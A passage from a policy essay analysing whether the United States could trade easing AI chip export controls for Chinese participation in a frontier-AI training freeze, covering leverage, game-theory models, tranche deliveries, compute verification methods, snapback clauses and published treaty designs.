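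The probabilities are invented, but the expected loss is most sensitive to the chance of a breakout. Moving ten percentage points from "holds" to "breakout" adds 0.31 years to the expected loss, while moving them to "ends on schedule" adds 0.13. For a freeze meant to last, an American negotiator should therefore worry mainly about a breakout. A pause with a fixed end date can't hold indefinitely. If it has a 90% chance of ending on schedule and a 10% chance of breaking, the expected loss is about 1.5 years. Four-fifths of that comes from the scheduled end, so better detection of cheating would barely reduce it.

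The formula treats the chance of a breakout as fixed, although relief could change it. More chips would make a breakout quicker and so more tempting, though a government with better access to chips might have less reason to leave the freeze. The formula also counts only what Washington would lose, not the value of the freeze it would get in return. Someone who thinks an unrestrained race is very dangerous might gladly give up a year and a half of compute growth to stop it.

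### How near superintelligence is

How much harm a breakout would do depends above all on what the winner would gain. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (February 2026) based its case for looser controls on this point. It took the question from Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman, who had asked in *Foreign Affairs* a month earlier whether AI would accelerate towards superintelligence or level off for a long time.

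If superintelligence is close and requires the best chips, holding China back by even a few years could give American companies a permanent lead, and selling China good chips would be reckless. If AI has levelled off, models become commodities that compete on price and convenience. Strict controls would then protect a lead of little value while shutting American suppliers out of the high end of the world's largest chip market and leaving it to Chinese ones. Brookings thought AI had levelled off, writing that scaling "seems to have hit a wall" and that GLM-5, a Chinese model, could match American models at coding while using only Chinese chips.

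That premise no longer holds. Bogaart and colleagues reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record on Epoch AI's capabilities index, scoring higher than an earlier trend for reasoning models predicted. Rhodium Group thinks that full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human help, is not yet possible but may be near. By Brookings' reasoning, the case for selling advanced chips is now weaker than it was in February.

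How much weaker depends on whether full self-improvement would give the first country to reach it a decisive lead. Rhodium Group describes this as the central dispute in American chip policy. Anthropic and many supporters of tight controls think it might, and that the United States has limited time to use its compute advantage. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and others see full self-improvement as one more step in ordinary development. In the formula, the cost of a breakout is close to that of a scheduled end on Huang's view, but could be far higher on Anthropic's. If losing the race to full self-improvement were as bad as losing ten years of compute growth, the expected cost in the first example would double to about 1.4 years, and the 10% chance of a breakout would account for nearly three-quarters of it.

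A freeze complicates the argument because it would itself determine whether superintelligence was near. While the freeze held, neither country could build superintelligence, and relief would shrink the American lead about as little as Brookings supposed. If the freeze broke down, the US would face the situation Sullivan and Feldman feared, with China already holding the chips.

### What American chipmakers would gain

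Relief would also earn American companies money. Nvidia got 20 to 25% of its revenue from China before the controls, according to McGuire. IAPS thought the rule would allow sales of 890,000 H200s. At roughly $30,000 a chip, those would sell for about $27 billion, and the US government would take a quarter of that. The fewer than 200,000 that Beijing was ready to approve would bring in less than $6 billion. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, put the business that the controls leave to Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese chipmakers at $70 billion. Nvidia couldn't expect to win all of that back, since Beijing wants Chinese firms to have it.

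Not all sales to China would be extra sales. When factories can't make enough chips to meet demand, selling a chip to China means a customer elsewhere doesn't get one, as the Institute for Progress (IFP) pointed out when it assessed a proposed sale of the B30A, a Blackwell chip designed for China. Nvidia then gains little beyond a higher price, and American compute falls as Chinese compute rises. A freeze on training could change that. If American laboratories no longer needed chips for ever larger training runs, and demand for running models didn't make up the difference, Nvidia would have spare chips and Chinese orders would become much more valuable to it.

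## Whether offers or threats would bring China in

The United States could offer to ease its export controls if China joined a freeze, or threaten to tighten them if China refused. Both approaches rely on leverage, the ability to change another party's choice by offering or withholding something it values. The United States could also leave the controls out of the talks and keep them in place as a safeguard, whatever China decides.

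People who favour an offer assume that Beijing wants American technology enough to limit its own AI development, and that it would keep to the limits after getting it. People who favour a threat assume that tighter controls would hurt China more than a freeze would. They also need Beijing to believe that the pressure would stop once it signed. Keeping the controls fixed appeals to people who expect China to cheat, and to some who think it will accept limits for its own reasons.

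If China accepts an offer, the US has to hand over chips or machines, but it never has to carry out a threat that works. The US keeps its chips if China turns down an offer, whereas if China defies a threat, the US must either carry it out and face retaliation, probably over rare earths, or lose credibility. The economist Thomas Schelling described this difference between promises and threats in 1960.

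### Threats, pressure and fixed controls

Goldstein and Salib think China will refuse permanent second place, so they argued in October 2026 that Washington must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. Their subtitle, *Trade Throttling for Pacing*, suggests that the United States would hold back from throttling if China slowed down in return. Their *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025) had already called for international collaboration, and the later essay keeps that goal but adds pressure on China.

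If throttling means cutting off compute, Washington has several ways to do it. Revoking the H200 licences would achieve little, since Beijing has kept most of those chips out. Chinese firms would suffer more if Washington refused licences to the foreign data centres that serve them, or stopped them from renting compute inside the United States. But a threat does not solve the problem Goldstein and Salib start from, because if China signs only to avoid throttling, it keeps its current compute and models and remains second to the United States. The deal would also need a ceiling China could reach, or some relief from export controls.

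Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, opposes easing the controls in any deal with China. The Wire China quoted him in 2025 as saying that strong controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment "should not be up for negotiation", because America should never surrender the military and intelligence advantages of frontier AI. Refusing to bargain may also help keep allies cooperating. Kazuto Suzuki of the University of Tokyo told the same publication that Japan had accepted losing Chinese business because it could not accept conflict with the United States. If Washington traded the controls away, Japanese companies might feel they had given up those sales for nothing, and their government might resist the next American request.

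Amodei also wants to keep the controls, but he wants a slowdown too. In his September plan, he asks democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". In Bauschard's account, Amodei thinks that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. With a nine-month lead, American laboratories could devote up to nine months to safety without any agreement from Beijing. Tighter controls would lengthen that lead and relief would shorten it, so on this view relief makes sense only if the freeze offered in return is likely to hold.

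Amodei's plan offers China a slowdown in American frontier AI development but no easing of chip controls. In November he welcomed the new channel for reporting AI incidents, a form of cooperation that doesn't require easing them. A freeze might not require it either. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is already the rational choice for each state. If so, Beijing would need assurance that American laboratories would slow down, but no further concessions. Chinese state media, however, saw the combination of slower AI and tighter chip controls as an attempt to contain China.

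McGuire, who led AI policy towards China on Biden's National Security Council, makes the fullest case for pressure in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He recommends "maximum pressure", in which Washington closes every loophole in the controls and keeps the controls out of its talks with Beijing. He rejects both loosening the controls in the hope that Beijing behaves and waiting for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis to change Chinese minds. He estimates that China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms this year, and that tighter controls could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24.

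Under McGuire's plan, Washington would tighten the controls whatever China did, and China could not get them eased by signing, so the plan is not a threat in the usual sense. He expects Beijing to negotiate because it would come to fear American AI and want limits on it. China's reward would therefore be American restraint, but Washington would have little reason to restrain itself if it had a two-year lead. The shared danger McGuire emphasises, terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, might justify modest limits on releasing models but hardly a freeze.

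McGuire draws partly on the AI talks the two governments held in Geneva in 2024. The United States sent technical experts, he writes, and China sent diplomats who complained about the chip controls. He concludes that Beijing treats safety talks as a way to get technology. Mark Beall argued in Townhall that the talks failed because the United States lacked leverage, which he thinks it now has. The complaints fit both accounts. They suggest that Beijing wanted relief from the controls, at least in 2024, but not that it would have accepted limits on its AI in exchange.

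Supporters of firm controls also disagree about Beijing's attitude to arms control. McGuire says China is extremely sceptical of it and that Chinese military strategists blame it for weakening the Soviet Union. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, published the opposite view, that Beijing strongly favours arms control on AI because it is behind and intends to cheat. If McGuire is right, it would be hard to get China to sign an agreement. If the institute is right, China would sign readily and then cheat, so Washington would gain little by using offers or threats to get its signature.

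### Whether pressure makes a deal harder

Some people who want a pause think the controls make one harder to negotiate. They argue that a deal needs both leverage and trust. In their view, the United States already has plenty of leverage over China through its general power, but there is little trust between the two countries and the controls reduce it further. They think easing the controls would not restore relations to what they were in 2021, but would leave more trust than keeping them.

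They also argue that the United States would give up more in an equal freeze if its lead were wider. If a freeze let both countries reach the same ceiling and then stop, the United States would lose whatever lead it had. A president who might accept losing a three-month lead could easily refuse to lose a two-year lead gained through maximum pressure.

The history of nuclear arms control gives this argument some support. In 1963, nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States still had far more warheads than the Soviet Union. The two countries agreed that year on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests, but did not limit the size of either arsenal. They signed the first treaty to cap long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had largely caught up. An AI freeze resembles the missile cap more than the hotline. But much else changed between 1963 and 1972, including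 both countries' leaders.

Supporters of the controls reply that China will agree to stop only if the alternative is worse, which it is for a country losing the race. If Washington equalised compute first, China would be well placed to race and would have less reason to sign. They compare this to disarming, which a country does as part of a treaty and not beforehand. They add that the existing controls have already done diplomatic damage, which lifting them would not undo.

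This is a good argument against unconditional relief, but relief granted as China meets its obligations would itself be part of a treaty. The diplomatic damage to Washington is also not all in the past, because each new restriction adds to it, as Beijing's reaction to the November rule showed. China Books Review's *Before parity* had predicted that China would see stricter chip controls as a violation of the status quo agreed at Busan.

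The lack of trust matters less if each government gains from a deal and can verify that the other is complying. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that pacing requires mutual self-interest, not mutual trust. Arms control has always been an arrangement between potential enemies. But a Chinese leader must judge whether Washington would ease the controls as promised, and another round of tightening during a truce would make that promise harder to believe.

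Heavy pressure could also provoke the conflict that a freeze is supposed to prevent. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI if they thought US companies were close to human-level AI. They might see a large American lead as a sign that they had little time left to act. This danger is speculative, but it would grow with the size of the lead, which McGuire wants to make as large as possible.

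### Pressure and relief in a model

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading country and one that is six months behind. Each government gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 1 if both race, 3.2 if it breaks out successfully and 0.6 if its rival does. Breaking out therefore pays unless monitoring would catch it in time. How much monitoring that takes depends on the response window, the time a secret programme in the trailing country would need to reach the leader's frozen frontier:

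monitoring required = 0.383 ÷ window in months

The 0.383 represents the temptation to break out. Each government gains 1.5 more from cooperating than from racing but loses 27 for each unit of monitoring, so neither will accept more than 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056 units. The window must therefore be at least 6.9 months. In Gan's main case, the window starts at 12 months and shrinks as compute grows. After month 18.9, it is too short for the agreement to be worthwhile.

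Pressure on the trailing country has two opposing effects in this model. If chip controls slow that country's own research by a quarter, the window grows from 12 months to 13.5. But the trailing country may find the agreement less attractive if it expects to do badly in a race. The main case assumes that an open race would give each side half of the eventual control over AI. If the leader would instead win 55%, the agreement lasts only until month 10.8, and at 60% it lasts until month 2.9. Gan chose the inputs for illustration, so they cannot settle which effect is larger. The results do suggest that if China were convinced it was losing, it might sign a less durable deal.

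Easing export controls shortens the window. If the trailing country had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring a breakout would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Smaller offers would also shorten the window. Rough interpolation between Gan's cases, using the square-root rule drawn from Parrack's estimate, gives about 8.5 months for a compute gap of nine to one and about 6.7 months for three to one, which is slightly below the minimum. Halving the cost of monitoring would lower that minimum to under 3.5 months, so a generous offer of compute makes much more sense if inspections are cheap.

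In a version of the model where a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart development after a breakout. Its threat to race becomes credible only after about six months of safety research. A government's threat to resume development would thus be less convincing the more it feared AI. Beijing would have more reason to believe a threat to cut off chips, because Washington could do that without training a dangerous model.

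### How much chips can buy

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) doubts that chips provide much leverage. It argues that smugglers get around the controls, that better algorithms reduce the need for computing power, and that countries benefit from AI by putting it to use quickly, often with smaller models. It proposes working with allies to supplement the chip controls with limits on training compute, on what users may ask a model, and on who may rent access to one.

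Black-market H200 prices in China tripled in a year, which suggests that smugglers have not met demand and weakens the smuggling argument. Better algorithms also help the country with more compute, and compute matters more as models do more of the AI research. Using AI across an economy takes many chips too, even if each model is small. Chatham House's argument about the long run is more convincing. Chinese companies will keep finding ways around any single control, so a threat based on chips alone would probably weaken over time.

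*Before parity* suggests that Washington could offer China highly controlled access to Mythos, an advanced Anthropic model, instead of chips in exchange for restraint. The United States could switch off that access at once if China broke the agreement, whereas chips already delivered would keep working. But Chinese developers might use the model's answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation, and Beijing, which already worries about relying on American chips, might not want to rely on an American model either.

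### Whether leverage expires

One argument for making an offer soon is that China will need American technology less each year. Rhodium Group's scenarios allow a rough test of this. Moving from the transactional policy in those scenarios to strict enforcement would widen the compute gap in 2027 from 7:1 to 12:1. If American compute were the same under both policies, China would have about 42% less compute under strict enforcement (1 − 7/12). By 2030, the same change would reduce China's compute by about 71% if its chip production stayed weak, and by 40% if production grew fast.

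On these figures, American leverage over compute would grow in one case and hold roughly steady in the other, at least until 2030. However, the calculation assumes that Chinese firms will rely on American chips until then. If Beijing keeps rationing those chips, as it has with the H200, its companies will have less to lose. A transactional policy would therefore keep China dependent only if Beijing let its companies buy enough American chips.

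Leverage from chipmaking equipment is likely to fade sooner. Machines that Chinese suppliers cannot yet make are valuable to Beijing, but they will be worth little once those suppliers can make equivalents. They are also worth less if the decisive period in AI is near, because new machines take a long time to start producing chips. Equipment is one of the few things Beijing might make concessions for, so if Washington is ever going to offer it, it has a reason to do so early.

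Automated AI research would make compute more decisive, so finished chips and rented compute would give the US more leverage. Beijing would want them more, but Washington would also lose more by handing them over, so an offer would not necessarily be easier to agree on. A threat would more clearly become stronger, because withholding compute would hurt China more without much additional harm to the US.

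But waiting for this leverage could defeat the purpose of a freeze. Strict enforcement would take about a year to widen the compute gap, and McGuire's longer capability lead would presumably take at least as long to build. American laboratories would keep developing models in the meantime. If they automated their own research before the pressure worked, a freeze would come too late to stop what many of its supporters most want to prevent.

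An early offer could also shorten the response window. In Gan's model, the agreement stops being worthwhile after month 18.9 if compute doubles every six months, but after month 10.9 if it doubles every three. Relief that sped up Chinese compute growth would have a similar effect, though the model does not test relief for China alone. Signing early but delaying the relief would reduce this problem, if Beijing were willing to wait.

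### When each approach would work best

An offer needs to include something that Beijing values more than Washington would mind giving up. This is hard to find in a race, because the chips that help China most also shrink the American lead most. A freeze could make this easier, because Chinese companies would want compute to serve customers, while Washington would mainly fear a secret training run. If inspectors could reliably tell those uses apart, both governments could gain from chip sales. The offer would also have to include goods that Beijing could not get by restricting mineral exports, and it would have to hold even if Washington changed its mind.

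A threat would be a better choice than an offer if Chinese firms still depended heavily on American compute and Washington could cut it off, including smuggled chips and compute rented abroad. Washington would also have to withstand China's retaliation over rare earths for longer than Beijing could withstand the loss of compute, and Beijing would have to believe that signing would end the pressure. That last condition looks the most doubtful at present, because the November rule came during a truce.

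Keeping the controls fixed would be best if Martin and Kelly are right that restraint is already in each country's interest, because Washington would not need to offer China anything to sign. It would also be best if Beijing intended to sign and then cheat, since a wide compute gap would give the United States more time to respond. And if China will not sign on any terms Washington could accept, American laboratories can slow down only by using up their lead, which easing the controls would have shortened.

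## How relief could be tied to compliance

Washington would offer chips to reward China for joining a freeze, but China could use the same chips to break out of it. Memory, chipmaking equipment and rented compute pose the same problem to different degrees. Negotiators could limit the danger by delivering chips slowly, renting them out instead of selling them, or controlling where they go. How well these measures work depends mostly on how soon someone would notice a breach.

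### Delivering chips in tranches

Tranches are batches that Washington would release one at a time, for as long as China kept to the freeze. Take an agreement that lets China buy 800,000 H200s in eight tranches of 100,000, one at the start of each quarter. China begins a forbidden training run at the start of the fourth quarter. Inspectors find it at the end of the fifth, and Washington cancels the remaining deliveries. China then holds 500,000 chips, whereas it would have held all 800,000 if Washington had delivered them at once. In general:

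chips held at discovery = tranche size × (tranches before the breach + tranches between breach and discovery)

In the example that is 100,000 × (3 + 2), or 500,000 chips, of which 200,000 arrived after the cheating had begun. The table keeps the same starting date and changes only the time inspectors need. Its last column assumes that every delivered chip is used for the forbidden run and works at the speed given earlier for an H100, since the H200 has the same raw processing speed.

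| Time from breach to discovery | Chips China holds | Chips withheld | Operations completed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 400,000 | 400,000 | 1.3 × 10^27 |
| Two quarters | 500,000 | 300,000 | 2.8 × 10^27 |
| Three quarters | 600,000 | 200,000 | 4.7 × 10^27 |
| Four quarters | 700,000 | 100,000 | 6.9 × 10^27 |
| Five quarters | 800,000 | None | 9.5 × 10^27 |

If detection takes more than a year, tranches achieve almost nothing. Even fast detection may come too late, because China needs only enough chips to finish one important training run. With the 400,000 chips it holds in the fourth quarter, it could complete a run of 10^27 operations, the ceiling Aguirre proposed, in about ten weeks. In the example, it would have had the finished model for almost four months before inspectors noticed. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) defines early detection as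 detection before the violator gains any meaningful advantage. The inspectors in the example fail to meet that standard, although the tranches kept 300,000 chips out of China.

Limiting how many chips China can divert may therefore help more than limiting how many it receives. If inspectors watched the data centres closely enough that China could secretly use only a fifth of the delivered chips, the same run would take more than nine months.

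Washington could also change the schedule. If the tranches came every six months, China would hold 300,000 chips when inspectors found the breach, but it would wait three and a half years for the last tranche. Making the early tranches small and the later ones large would help too. If they rose from 25,000 to 175,000 chips, China could hold 350,000 when the breach was found. But a patient government would wait for the last delivery before it cheated, since Washington would then have nothing left to withhold.

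Deliveries without an end date would solve that problem, at least in theory. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because each generation soon makes the last one uncompetitive. A buyer who wants to stay at the frontier therefore always needs the next delivery. But a freeze weakens this argument. If the frontier stands still, an H200 delivered this year will be just as able to carry out a forbidden run in three years, so threatening to withhold newer chips will be less effective.

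### Keeping control of the chips

If Washington rented out the 800,000 chips instead, China would hold none of them after a breach. The operator would still have to notice a forbidden run before it finished, but it has some of the information it needs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that cloud companies already record chip-hours, network layout and power use for billing and other purposes. Software can use these records to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. But researchers measured that accuracy with cooperative customers, and nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. A customer could also split a job between several companies, none of which would see the whole.

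A more physical approach is to rent out compute that is good for running models but bad for training them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. By the figures given earlier, 128 H100s running a model the size of Llama 3.1 would produce at most 64,000 tokens a second, or about a quarter of a megabyte of text. A link just fast enough to carry that text would take about five weeks to transfer the model's parameters once. Ordinary training exchanges roughly that much data after every batch, so the groups could not work together on a large run. A single group would need more than seven months to reach even 10^24 operations.

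Engineers are trying to reduce the data that chips must exchange during training. In one method, "islands" of chips each train their own copy of the model and swap updates only occasionally. Even 30 swaps would take about three years over these links, although heavy compression could shorten that considerably. Slow links would also make it harder to copy a finished model out of the building. This arrangement would suit a freeze that stops training but leaves use unrestricted, if Beijing would accept relying on foreign data centres.

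If China insists on having the chips at home, Washington could deliver them only to data centres that inspectors monitor. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes such a rule. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared site that accepts continuous checks. A country would give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and inspectors could watch the move. If the deal in the example used this rule, inspectors would count the chips already delivered before Washington released the next 100,000, and a missing batch would show up within a quarter.

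*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a commercial benefit of such checks. If exporters could verify how customers used their chips, governments might be able to meet their security aims without banning sales to whole countries, and American companies could earn more.

Monitoring would not let Washington recover the chips. The Chinese government could expel the inspectors, keep the data centres running and openly break the freeze. Washington would know at once, which is much better than discovering a secret training run after six months, but the chips would still be in China. Scher and colleagues mention the option of putting important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could seize it if its owner left the agreement, but for China this would be little different from renting chips.

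Location checks would help inspectors keep track of chips between visits. A trusted server sends a chip a cryptographic challenge and times the response. Because no signal travels faster than light, a response that arrives within a thousandth of a second must come from within 150 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

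The check relies on a secret key inside the chip. As Scher and Thiergart point out, someone who extracted the key could respond from a different place and fake the chip's location. Location checks also don't show what a chip is doing, so they could catch smuggling but not a forbidden run in a declared data centre. Beijing, which already suspected that the H20 could be tracked, might find the checks more acceptable if they also applied to chips in the United States and used servers that both governments trusted.

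### What inspectors could check now

The table shows how ready the main methods are. Most ratings are from Ansari (April 2026), and the one for network taps follows Baker and colleagues.

| Method | What it would reveal or do | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors on site | Whether the declared chips are still there | Usable now |
| Cloud companies' records | How much compute each customer uses | Usable now |
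| Power monitoring | Large undeclared data centres | Usable now for rough detection |
| Location checks by software | Whether a chip has moved | Near-term |
| Network taps | What a group of chips has been computing | Needs research and testing |
| Meters built into chips | How many operations a chip has performed | Needs research and testing |
| Off-switches built into chips | Disable a chip after a breach | Needs research and testing |

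Verifying an agreement signed soon would depend mostly on people. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think whistleblower programmes and interviews could begin with little preparation, although nobody knows how well these would work against a determined state. They expect that states could get around the technical layers until much more research is done. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful, because physical access can often make up for missing technology. For example, inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately.

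The harder task is to check what thousands of declared chips are doing without exposing company secrets. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes one way. Devices on the data centre's network record evidence of the chips' work. The operator keeps the record but gives the inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of it, which would no longer match if anyone later altered the record. The inspectors then pick parts of the record at random, and the operator has to open those parts for checking in a secure environment.

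Inspectors can combine such checks with compute accounting, in which they add up the chip-hours they have verified and check whether the remainder would be enough for a forbidden run. A lower ceiling requires more exact accounts. At the H100's speed, 100,000 chips would take about nine and a half months to perform 10^27 operations, so a run that broke Aguirre's ceiling would be very hard to leave out of the accounts. The same chips could perform 10^24 operations, the ceiling in the draft treaty, in seven hours, or about 0.3% of the site's time in a quarter. If a random check always exposed a false record, inspectors would need nearly 1,000 checks to have a 95% chance of catching a run that short. However, a single run just over the lower ceiling would produce a model much weaker than those both countries already have, so inspectors could concentrate on larger or repeated breaches.

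Hidden data centres are a bigger problem than declared ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that sites with more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable, because they draw around 10 megawatts and need conspicuous cooling equipment. In one test, software trained to recognise data centres in satellite images found every site above that size and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container.

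These findings apply to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the largest would be difficult to conceal. With a site at the top of that range, China could complete Aguirre's 10^27 operations in under ten months without using any chips delivered under the deal.

SemiAnalysis estimates that China already has more than enough smuggled chips for this and may have more than the 800,000 in the example. Scher and colleagues would give each country 120 days to register its clusters. To comply, the Chinese government would have to declare chips that Washington says China should not have. A sensible agreement would make this declaration a condition of the first tranche and rule out punishing the owners. Otherwise, Washington would track the chips it sold but miss a similar number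 of smuggled ones.

Electricity records could help inspectors find smaller sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that even 16 H100s with cooling draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American homes. Few businesses use power so steadily. British Columbia's power company faced a similar problem with cannabis growers, who at the peak were stealing electricity at about 4,000 sites of roughly this size. It cut the thefts by more than 80% by comparing the power entering each part of the network with the power recorded on customers' meters.

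A cheater could avoid this by putting chips behind the meter of a factory that already uses a lot of power. Inspectors would then have to visit sites likely to be hiding chips. Parshall estimates that in many scenarios the United States would need around 30,000 visits a year, about as many as its workplace safety inspectors make now. In China, inspectors would need electricity records from state-owned grid companies, so they would depend on the government they were checking.

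Parshall aims to find hidden training within two years. The target comes from an estimate of the longest training run worth starting, since a run begun later with better chips and methods would overtake a longer one. Under a strict treaty, hardware, algorithms and spending would together grow by about 0.49 a year in logarithmic terms, which puts the limit at 1 ÷ 0.49, or about two years. A hidden run of 10^27 operations over that time would need roughly 20,000 H100s. Two years is far too slow for the tranches, because all 800,000 chips would have arrived before anyone found the breach.

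Counting chips would also fail to detect research that makes training more efficient. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on such research, some for covert projects and others for organisations that governments already know about. If checks on research were weak, a cheater could get more out of each delivered chip over time, even if inspectors knew exactly where it was.

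At the start of an agreement, Washington could probably keep good track of the chips it had delivered, but it would know less about what they were doing and little about small hidden sites. *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would need special monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides trusted. Washington could keep the first tranches small until that equipment was working.

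### Snapback and the Iran deal

A snapback clause would restore the export controls if China broke the freeze. It could stop future sales, because a seller needs a licence before each shipment and Washington can refuse one, but it could not recover chips already in China. In the example, snapback would withhold 300,000 chips and leave China with 500,000.

Snapback would be far more powerful if chips needed regular permission to run. Ansari describes a design in which each chip drops to 1% of its normal performance unless its cryptographic licence is regularly renewed. Washington could then restore the controls even on chips already delivered. But Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to four years to develop such hardware and another four years to deploy it widely. Beijing would also have to install chips with an acknowledged version of the "backdoor" it feared in the H20. Scher and colleagues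 raise the possibility of mutual switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's clusters. That would be fairer, but a fault or false alarm could disable a large part of either country's AI.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is the best-known use of snapback. Iran agreed to remove about two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and to ship nearly all its enriched uranium abroad. The United States, the European Union and the United Nations lifted their main nuclear sanctions only after international inspectors confirmed these steps in January 2016. If a party later complained of a serious breach, the UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so neither Russia nor China could use its own veto to stop the sanctions from returning.

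Negotiators could copy two parts of this for chips. China would declare its data centres and let inspectors in before the first delivery. After a formal complaint, deliveries would stop until both governments agreed to resume them, so China could not keep the chips coming by prolonging the dispute.

The Iranian snapback also could not undo what happened before it was triggered, which is the weakness that matters most here. It did not apply retroactively to contracts companies had already signed. The Trump administration left the deal in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was within the limits, and Iran began to exceed them the following year. By June 2025, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback that August, which restored the sanctions in September but did nothing about the enriched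 uranium.

The comparison with Iran fails in an important respect, because Iran's reward was access to money and trade, which could help its nuclear programme only indirectly. Giving China chips would be more like giving Iran centrifuges. Iran also faced stronger powers that accepted no new limits on their own nuclear programmes, whereas a freeze would bind the United States too, and China could respond to reimposed chip controls by cutting off rare earths. Inspectors could measure how far Iran had enriched its uranium, but a forbidden training run uses the same chips as permitted work and leaves no comparable physical trace.

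### Two designs

Two published proposals would make access to chips depend on compliance with international rules, but they ask for very different things in return.

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, proposed in 2024, borrows from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international AI agency would set safeguards and check that governments enforced them. Countries that produce advanced chips, or the machines for making them, would sell large quantities only to states the agency had certified. A state that lost its certification would lose access to new chips but could regain access by improving its rules. The agreement would begin with random audits and a chip register, and later add security features to the chips.

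Belfield's plan would keep the American controls in place at first and probably strengthen them. Belfield expects China to start outside the agreement, partly because of the controls themselves and partly because of American fears of espionage. But China would have a way to get the controls loosened, because certification would automatically qualify it for Blackwell chips, which no Chinese action would do at present.

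Belfield's safeguards concern the safety and security of frontier training but would not freeze it. To use the plan for this bargain, negotiators would have to add a ceiling on training to the conditions for certification. They would also have to persuade Beijing to accept the judgement of an agency that it had not helped to found and whose early members would mostly be American allies.

The plan relies on the producing countries making something that nobody else can. Even if they do, Beijing has little reason to seek a certificate while it puts self-reliance ahead of buying American chips, as it has with the H200.

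The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft goes much further. Its purpose is to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The United States and China would jointly lead the agreement through an executive council. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve any training run between 10^22 operations and the ceiling of 10^24. American data centres would come under the same monitoring as Chinese ones.

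The draft does not specify what would happen to existing American controls on China, but its trade rules would change them considerably. Chip sales between members would have a presumption of approval, and an international technical body would authorise and track every transfer. Washington would therefore have to drop its policy of refusing Blackwell chips to Chinese buyers, although it could still use its council veto to block particular transfers. Chipmaking equipment would have no such presumption, and each transfer would need the agreement of the whole council, so Washington could keep its equipment controls for as long as it liked.

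Scher and colleagues are stricter about equipment because a country might join the agreement, build up its chip industry and then leave. This is sound protection against breakout, but it makes the offer less attractive to Beijing. China would get easier access to chips it has been turning away and no assurance about the machines it probably wants most.

The draft's answer to a breakout is also weaker than it looks. A country that left would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters and AI chipmaking equipment, but a country leaving to race would have strong reason to refuse. The other members could then respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes, which would be extremely dangerous against a nuclear power.

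Decisions about breaches have a similar problem, because the council acts only by consensus and its first members would be the United States and China. China would therefore have to consent to a surprise inspection of a suspected Chinese site, and to a formal finding that it had broken the rules. Each country could still act on what its own intelligence agencies found. But a snapback clause modelled on the Iran deal, in which deliveries stop unless both sides agree to continue, would suit this council better than a clause that requires a formal finding first.

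Both designs would also restrict sales to countries outside the agreement. Under the institute's draft, the United States and China would jointly refuse AI chips and chipmaking machines to non-members, so China would help run the controls instead of being their target. That could make a freeze easier to defend in Beijing. It would also close a gap, since a halt by the two leading countries would achieve little if a third could buy the chips and continue. Belfield warns that large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent such a system, and they would probably resent it more if two rivals had designed it without them.

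Shared controls could replace only part of the present ones. They would keep chips away from governments and companies that nobody monitored, but they would not limit a breakout by China, which is the main reason Washington restricts sales to it. That would require monitoring inside China or keeping the chips outside the country. Washington would also still have to police smuggling into China, because if the Chinese government could buy monitored chips openly, its only reason to smuggle others would be to avoid monitoring.

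## Whether Washington could make and keep the promise

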